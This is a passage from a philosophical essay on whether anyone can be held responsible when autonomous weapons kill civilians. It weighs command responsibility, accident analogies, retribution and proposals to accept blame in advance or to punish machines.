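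Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed a key that either did or didn't give the victim a painful electric shock, and each shock earned five cents. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other the agent followed the commander's orders. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they feel they caused the result, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

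Agents estimated an average of 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they watched. By this measure, commanders felt no more sense of agency when they gave the order than when they watched someone else decide.

The same participants gave a different answer when asked how responsible they had felt. They reported 89% as free agents, 81.5% as commanders and 41% as agents under orders. The difference between free agents and commanders was not statistically significant. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders said they felt responsible because they knew they ought to, and Oimann and Salatino also prefer the indirect measure for this reason. But an estimate of a delay is a poor substitute for asking people about responsibility. Commanders in this experiment also spoke their orders while agents pressed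 a key, so the lack of a hand movement might explain their longer estimates.

In a second experiment, with 33 women, the researchers therefore had commanders press a key too. Commanders and agents now judged different delays, so their estimates could not be compared directly. Averaged over all conditions, participants reported more responsibility as commanders (65%) than as agents (52%).

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) also tested commands to a robot in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. The first of its two studies had 40 participants, in pairs. One participant, in a brain scanner, either told a human or a robot whether to shock the other participant, or passed on the experimenter's orders to a human. Participants said they felt 82% responsible when they commanded the robot, 81% when they commanded the human and 56% when they passed on orders. Oimann and Salatino cite the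 paper's 2021 preprint as evidence that people feel more responsible when they command a robot, but the difference between 82% and 81% was inconclusive.

Brain activity linked to empathy for pain didn't differ significantly between these three roles. In some comparisons it was lower than in people who had delivered shocks themselves, but those people came from an earlier study. In the second study, which used EEG, the sense of agency didn't differ between commanders and intermediaries, whether a human or a robot carried out the order.

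These experiments have limited bearing on LAWS. The robot was a mechanical device that pressed whichever button the participant chose, so it had no discretion. The commanders also ordered every shock they were responsible for, whereas command responsibility matters most when a superior didn't order the crime.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Oimann and Salatino don't think this evidence rules out command responsibility. Psychologists can find out whom people blame and how responsible commanders feel, but these findings don't establish who deserves blame. Armies already hold officers responsible for their soldiers' crimes whether or not the officers feel responsible, partly so that they supervise their soldiers properly. Oimann and Salatino see no reason to treat the commander of a machine differently.

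Oimann and Salatino use the example of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops committed many atrocities against civilians and prisoners, including the Manila massacre. A military commission sentenced him to death, although prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. Yamashita said that his communications and command structure had broken down, and that he would have punished the culprits harshly if he had known. Two US Supreme Court justices wrote strong dissents. Oimann and Salatino point out that the case was controversial because Yamashita's control and knowledge were in doubt, and that nobody thought it mattered whether he felt responsible.

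The case supports their point about feelings, but it also illustrates the danger Oimann described in her survey. A court can punish a commander for his position when it is doubtful that he could have known about the crimes or stopped them. Applying the doctrine to weapons whose behavior nobody can predict could make such verdicts more common. The wish to encourage supervision doesn't justify these verdicts, because a commander can supervise a weapon only as far as he can learn about it and influence it.

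Oimann and Salatino reject the inference from feelings to responsibility, but they don't want ethicists to ignore psychology. Rules that fit how people behave are easier to apply, and the doctrine developed after the Second World War partly because the law lagged behind what people found morally repugnant. Their most concrete worry is that if the law classes machines as subordinates, superiors may try to shift the blame onto them, and may use them too often for that reason. This fits the finding that people are willing to blame an AI pilot, but it fits less well with the extra blame that the same participants gave to the general who sent it. The existing doctrine also doesn't let a superior escape liability by pointing to a guilty subordinate. The greater danger is probably that an army or the public would settle for blaming the machine and never investigate the commander.

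### The responsibility that nobody takes over

Oimann and Salatino nevertheless think that command responsibility cannot fully close the gap. They distinguish outcome responsibility, for the harm that actually occurred, from responsibility for deployment, for the decision to use a weapon that might cause harm. A soldier who commits a crime is responsible for it, and his commander may bear a share, but a machine that does the same thing can't be responsible. The commander is responsible for deploying the machine, but they argue that outcome responsibility for what it did can't pass to him completely. They call the remainder "residual responsibility".

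They find support for this in Kneer and Christen's survey, arguing that if all the responsibility had passed upwards, participants would have blamed the general who sent the machine as much as the human pilot. But a simpler explanation for the general's lower rating is that the human pilot chose to bomb men who were surrendering, while the general only ordered an attack on a factory. People can think the general did something less bad without thinking any responsibility is missing.

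Oimann and Salatino mention but don't answer an objection from Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who deny that there are responsibility gaps. To say that some blame is missing, we have to compare the actual case with a similar one in which a human pulled the trigger. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see no good reason to think that the same amount of blame is appropriate in both cases.

Oimann denies that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share, which makes it harder to say whether commanders can be held responsible for what the weapon does. If she is right, replacing a guilty pilot with a machine means there is one fewer guilty person, and the pilot's guilt doesn't pass to someone else.

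The distinction between the two kinds of responsibility can be kept without the idea of a remainder. Suppose that two commanders send identical drones to similar villages, with the same information and the same precautions. One drone kills the farmers, and the other returns without firing. If commanders are responsible only for deployment, these two are equally to blame, and nobody is responsible for the deaths. According to Lauwaert and Oimann, the commander whose drone killed the farmers may be punished for the deaths because he accepted the risk of them. Oimann's two co-authored papers conflict on this point, and neither explains why someone responsible for taking a risk is or isn't also responsible for the resulting harm.

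## Whether it matters if no one can be punished

Suppose nobody, including the commander, is to blame for the farmers' deaths. Some writers accept this but see no special problem, because soldiers with ordinary weapons also sometimes kill people without anyone being at fault.

### Gaps that war already has

In her survey, Oimann attributes this view to Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon. Smith compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who also surprise their commanders. Saxon finds it ironic that people worry about autonomous drones when "we tolerate similar gaps for other kinds of complex weaponry". Smith's comparison works only if the soldier is blameless too, for example because he made an honest mistake. If a soldier shoots civilians against orders, his commander may be blameless, but the soldier isn't, so there is no gap.

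In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers, whose judgement suffers from bias, emotion and physical limits. He also argues that accountability gaps already exist. A reliable cruise missile will sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier will sometimes attack a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank, but neither is a war crime. Heller concludes that the gaps autonomous weapons create are a concern only if they are larger than those with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

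However, fewer deaths need not mean a smaller responsibility gap. As an invented example, suppose human soldiers would unlawfully or mistakenly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and someone would be to blame for 60 of those deaths. Autonomous weapons would kill 50, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. The machines would save 50 lives, but deaths for which nobody is to blame would rise from 40 to 50. By Heller's test, that gap would be a concern, though most people would probably still choose the machines.

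Marta Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is real and wider than Heller says, but not inevitable. She blames laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, governments that lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike can feel innocent. The analyst thinks the commander pushed him into an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks he acted on good information. Calling the result a mistake can hide failures throughout the process.

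Bo also objects to comparing humans with machines, since armies mostly use them together. The magazine *+972* reported that staff using Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If the target is wrong, it is hard to separate the human's error from the machine's. Courts could also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found people still blamed pilots after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. She expects the law to rely less on intent and more on failures to supervise and on risks that people knew they were taking.

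Many of Bo's examples are not hard cases in Oimann's sense. If an officer approves a bombing after 20 seconds, either the officer or whoever set the pace was probably careless. Bo therefore gives good reason to think that fewer killings in war are blameless than armies claim, but less reason to think that a killing is worse when a machine did it and no one really is to blame.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds to Bo on accuracy and human-machine teams, but not on accountability. He calls his argument consequentialist. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. If the weapon's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones, Heller sees no moral argument against using it. Sparrow's objection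 is that the dead and their relatives are owed someone who answers for the killing, but Heller could fairly ask him why having such a person is worth additional deaths.

### Accidents

According to Oimann, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare harm by autonomous weapons to the collapse of a bridge. A bridge has a tolerance level, the minimum reliability it must achieve. Engineers must design for that level, contractors must build to it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge falls in conditions it should have withstood, at least one of these people is responsible. But if it falls in a once-in-a-century rainstorm, and protecting it against such storms would have cost too much, then possibly nobody is responsible. By the same reasoning, if the drone was as reliable as it had to be and everyone took the necessary precautions, the farmers died in an accident.

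Sebastian Köhler reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to police dogs and racehorses. A handler who neglects precautions is responsible if his dog bites a bystander. But if the handler was careful and the dog still bites someone, Köhler thinks it is correct that nobody is responsible.

Oimann complains that calling such harm an accident explains the whole gap away. That describes the view but doesn't refute it, since "accident" is the ordinary word for harm that is nobody's fault. A better objection is that the farmers bear the drone's risk and get nothing from it, while drivers at least benefit from an affordable bridge. The army accepts the risk on the farmers' behalf and spares its own troops by doing so.

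Unlike a freak storm, a known error rate also lets officials predict roughly how many mistakes will happen. Suppose the required standard allows the drone to misidentify one target in a thousand, and the army uses it ten thousand times. The officials who approved it could expect about ten wrongful attacks, even though they couldn't have predicted which ones. They are responsible for accepting that number. Whether they were wrong to accept it depends largely on how many civilians the army would have killed without the drone, so Heller's comparison between humans and machines helps to show whether they were careless.

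### The desire to punish

John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" in 2016. He draws on psychological evidence that people innately want to punish someone when they see morally harmful outcomes. If a robot causes the harm and nobody deserves punishment for it, this desire has no suitable target.

In her survey, Oimann uses the idea to argue against proposals to close the responsibility gap through what she calls practical arrangements, such as state responsibility, tort law and strict liability (liability without fault). For example, a government might have to compensate the farmers' families even if nobody had done anything wrong. Oimann accepts that such schemes repair harm and settle who pays. But she argues that they cannot satisfy victims' resentment, because the victims lack a guilty party to punish, not money. She writes that a thorough solution has to make retribution possible.

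Oimann's list of practical arrangements also includes strict liability in criminal law, which would let a court convict a commander who had done nothing wrong. Convicting him would be punishment, so her objection must be that he is not the right agent to punish. In a hard case, though, there is no right agent. She requires a solution to supply a guilty person, which no legal rule can do. Her argument shows that compensation leaves the gap open, but not that an open gap is bad.

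To show that, she would have to explain why people's desire to punish means that a solution must let them. People sometimes want to punish a careful driver who has killed a child, but nobody thinks the law should let them. Steven Kraaijeveld attacks the same step in a reply to Danaher, which Oimann and Tollon summarise in *Responsibility gaps and technology*. He uses a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by explaining where it comes from, to argue that our retributive intuitions cannot justify retributive blame. In his view, retribution might be appropriate when a highly autonomous robot does harm, but our intuitions about robots are not a reliable guide. He adds that we have some control over these intuitions.

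Kraaijeveld concludes that there is no retribution gap. This goes too far if the gap is just a desire to punish someone when there is no suitable target, since people can have that desire even if it isn't justified. The desire can also do damage if the families lose faith in the courts, or if the public demands the commander's conviction because he is the nearest human. These are reasons to manage the desire, for instance by explaining publicly what happened, but not to punish the commander.

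Oimann could answer that if the origins of retributive intuitions discredit them when a robot kills, they may also discredit them when a human murders someone, and few people would give up punishing murderers. But rejecting Kraaijeveld's debunking argument isn't enough to establish her conclusion. Retributivists usually hold that the guilty deserve punishment, which doesn't imply that someone must be guilty whenever there is a terrible death.

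### Accepting blame in advance

Someone could also fill the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person who understands the risks agrees beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call a similar commitment a moral gambit in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The person accepts moral responsibility for the weapon's actions, hoping nothing unintended will happen but aware that it might.

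Oimann groups both proposals with the compensation schemes, as ways of taking responsibility regardless of guilt. This is a little unfair to Taddeo and Blanchard, who want the person to accept blame as a judgement on his character as well as a legal burden. They also think the gambit is justified only for non-lethal weapons, so it would not justify using the drone.

Still, it is doubtful that consent can make anyone guilty. I can take over a friend's debt by agreeing to pay it, but agreeing to take the blame for his robbery doesn't make me guilty. The commander does more than agree, because he also sends the drone. But if he is to blame, it is because he sent it, and his signature adds little. So the gambit leads back to the question of whether someone who takes a justified risk is to blame for the resulting harm.

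Bartek Chomanski, in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), thinks philosophers have neglected the institutions in which people would make such commitments, and he doubts that the incentives inside armed forces would allow the gambit to work fairly. An officer whose promotion depended on signing would not be consenting freely, and his superiors would have good reason to find someone junior to sign.

The gambit could also harm the people who take it. In slides for a talk, Oimann (2025) warns that AI systems may lead people to offload their responsibility or to feel more responsible than they should. She connects the second danger with moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they have taken part in something deeply wrong. An officer who has signed for everything the drone does seems especially at risk of it.

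### Punishing the machine

If no human deserves punishment, perhaps the machine does. Daniel Tigard suggests that we can impose sanctions on it, such as limiting where it operates, restricting what it may do, or rewriting the faulty code. He admits that machines cannot suffer as we do, but he thinks they should face consequences and that some might learn from them. Thomas Hellström ties a machine's responsibility to how much autonomous power it has, and Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor argue that certain AI systems could even meet the mental requirement for a crime.

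In her survey, Oimann rejects holding the weapon itself responsible, at least with current technology, because its programming and hardware limit it. But biology and upbringing limit humans too. Lauwaert and Oimann give a better reason: there is no point in holding someone responsible if other people's blame can't affect them mentally or physically. The capacity to be affected is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Today's machines lack this capacity, so an army that grounds a drone to punish it only inconveniences itself.

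Lauwaert and Oimann don't think this settles the matter permanently. They grant that a robot that falls downstairs and cries out may show signs of pain without feeling any, much as a program can translate a sentence without understanding it. But they ask us to imagine that, over a month, a scientist replaces a person's neurons one by one with microchips that send the same signals. They then ask whether it is still nonsense to say that a robot might one day feel pain.

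The example assumes that the chips preserve sensation, which a sceptic would deny, so it can't show that silicon is capable of pain. Lauwaert and Oimann claim only that it is short-sighted to dismiss the idea. The example also doesn't apply to the drone, because nobody designed the drone's software to reproduce a nervous system. Lauwaert and Oimann add that people might be slow to blame machines even if machines could feel, because humans have long reserved moral responsibility for themselves.

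The psychological evidence suggests otherwise, since people such as Kneer and Christen's participants already blame machines to some extent. Oimann and Tollon list three possible responses without choosing between them. We could dismiss the reaction as a fallacy, admit that we have retributive tendencies towards robots but treat them as a possible source of error, or look for another explanation of them. But suppose the farmers' families felt satisfied after watching the army destroy the drone. They would no longer want to punish anyone, but nobody would have received a deserved punishment. If Oimann wants more than this, her real aim cannot be to satisfy resentment.

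### Prevention and respect

Tigard's sanctions look very much like repairs. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that repairs can do one of the main jobs of punishment even when no one can be punished. This is part of their case that a responsibility gap, if there were one, need not be a moral tragedy. They consider two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further wrongs and affirming the dignity of victims, and argue that each can be achieved in other ways.

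Punishment teaches people not to repeat an offence, but explanation and good example can too. With a machine, a programmer may be able to correct the fault directly. If a hiring algorithm ignores every application from a woman, fixing it prevents further injustice, whether or not anyone is to blame for what it has already done. Lauwaert and Oimann admit that some systems have so many layers that the designer cannot find the fault.

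Repairs also need someone willing to make them. An army that fears no blame may leave a useful weapon as it is, and a commander may avoid learning about its faults, as Kwik warned. But a responsibility gap doesn't protect careless people. If the army ignores what it learned from the first deaths, blame for the next ones is no longer hard to assign. The threat of blame still deters carelessness as long as investigators can find out what people knew. A more serious difficulty is that a learning system may fail in a new way each time. Engineers could teach the drone to recognise the farmers' tools, and it might then misclassify fishermen.

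According to the argument about dignity, a crime denies the victim's moral standing, and punishment contradicts that denial by hurting the offender. Lauwaert and Oimann agree that contradicting the denial is valuable, but they deny that punishment is the only way to do it. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible, a funeral can still show that his life had value.

This is easier to accept about a soldier than about the farmers, because killing an enemy soldier in war is often lawful. The farmers' families and neighbours would hold the funeral, and they never doubted that the farmers mattered. The doubt is whether the farmers mattered to the army that killed them. Even without a culprit, a public admission, an apology and a serious inquiry by that army would address this doubt better than a funeral would.

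Lauwaert and Oimann could also have made a stronger argument from their own premises. If punishment is a reply to someone's denial of the victim's worth, it has no purpose when nobody denied that worth. In a hard case, no one meant to harm the farmers or was careless about their lives. Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks sending such a weapon already treats people like vermin. But his objection is to the decision to use the weapon, and identifiable people made that decision.

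This view treats the gap as less serious than Oimann's survey does, but that is weak evidence that she changed her mind. Lauwaert is the chapter's first author and supervised her doctorate, and according to a footnote, the chapter is partly based on a book and two articles that he published between 2019 and 2021. The two positions are also compatible. In the survey, Oimann argues that compensation doesn't close the gap, and in the chapter, she and Lauwaert argue that an open gap may be tolerable. They conclude only that the gap isn't a tragedy on grounds of prevention or respect, and they allow that it might sometimes be a problem for other reasons.

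The victims' resentment, which mattered so much in the survey, could be one of those reasons. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the gap as a spontaneous tendency to punish with no proper candidate for punishment. But when they ask whether the gap is a problem, they discuss only prevention and dignity, not that tendency. The farmers' families might be as resentful as before even after the drone was repaired and a dignified funeral was held.

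Whether that counts against the chapter depends on what the families resent. If they are angry with a particular engineer or officer who did nothing wrong, their anger is understandable but mistaken. They are owed the truth about what happened, and probably compensation, but not his punishment. They may instead resent the decision to fly a drone over their fields when it was bound to make such mistakes now and then. They can direct that resentment at the people who made the decision, but the deaths alone don't settle whether it is justified.
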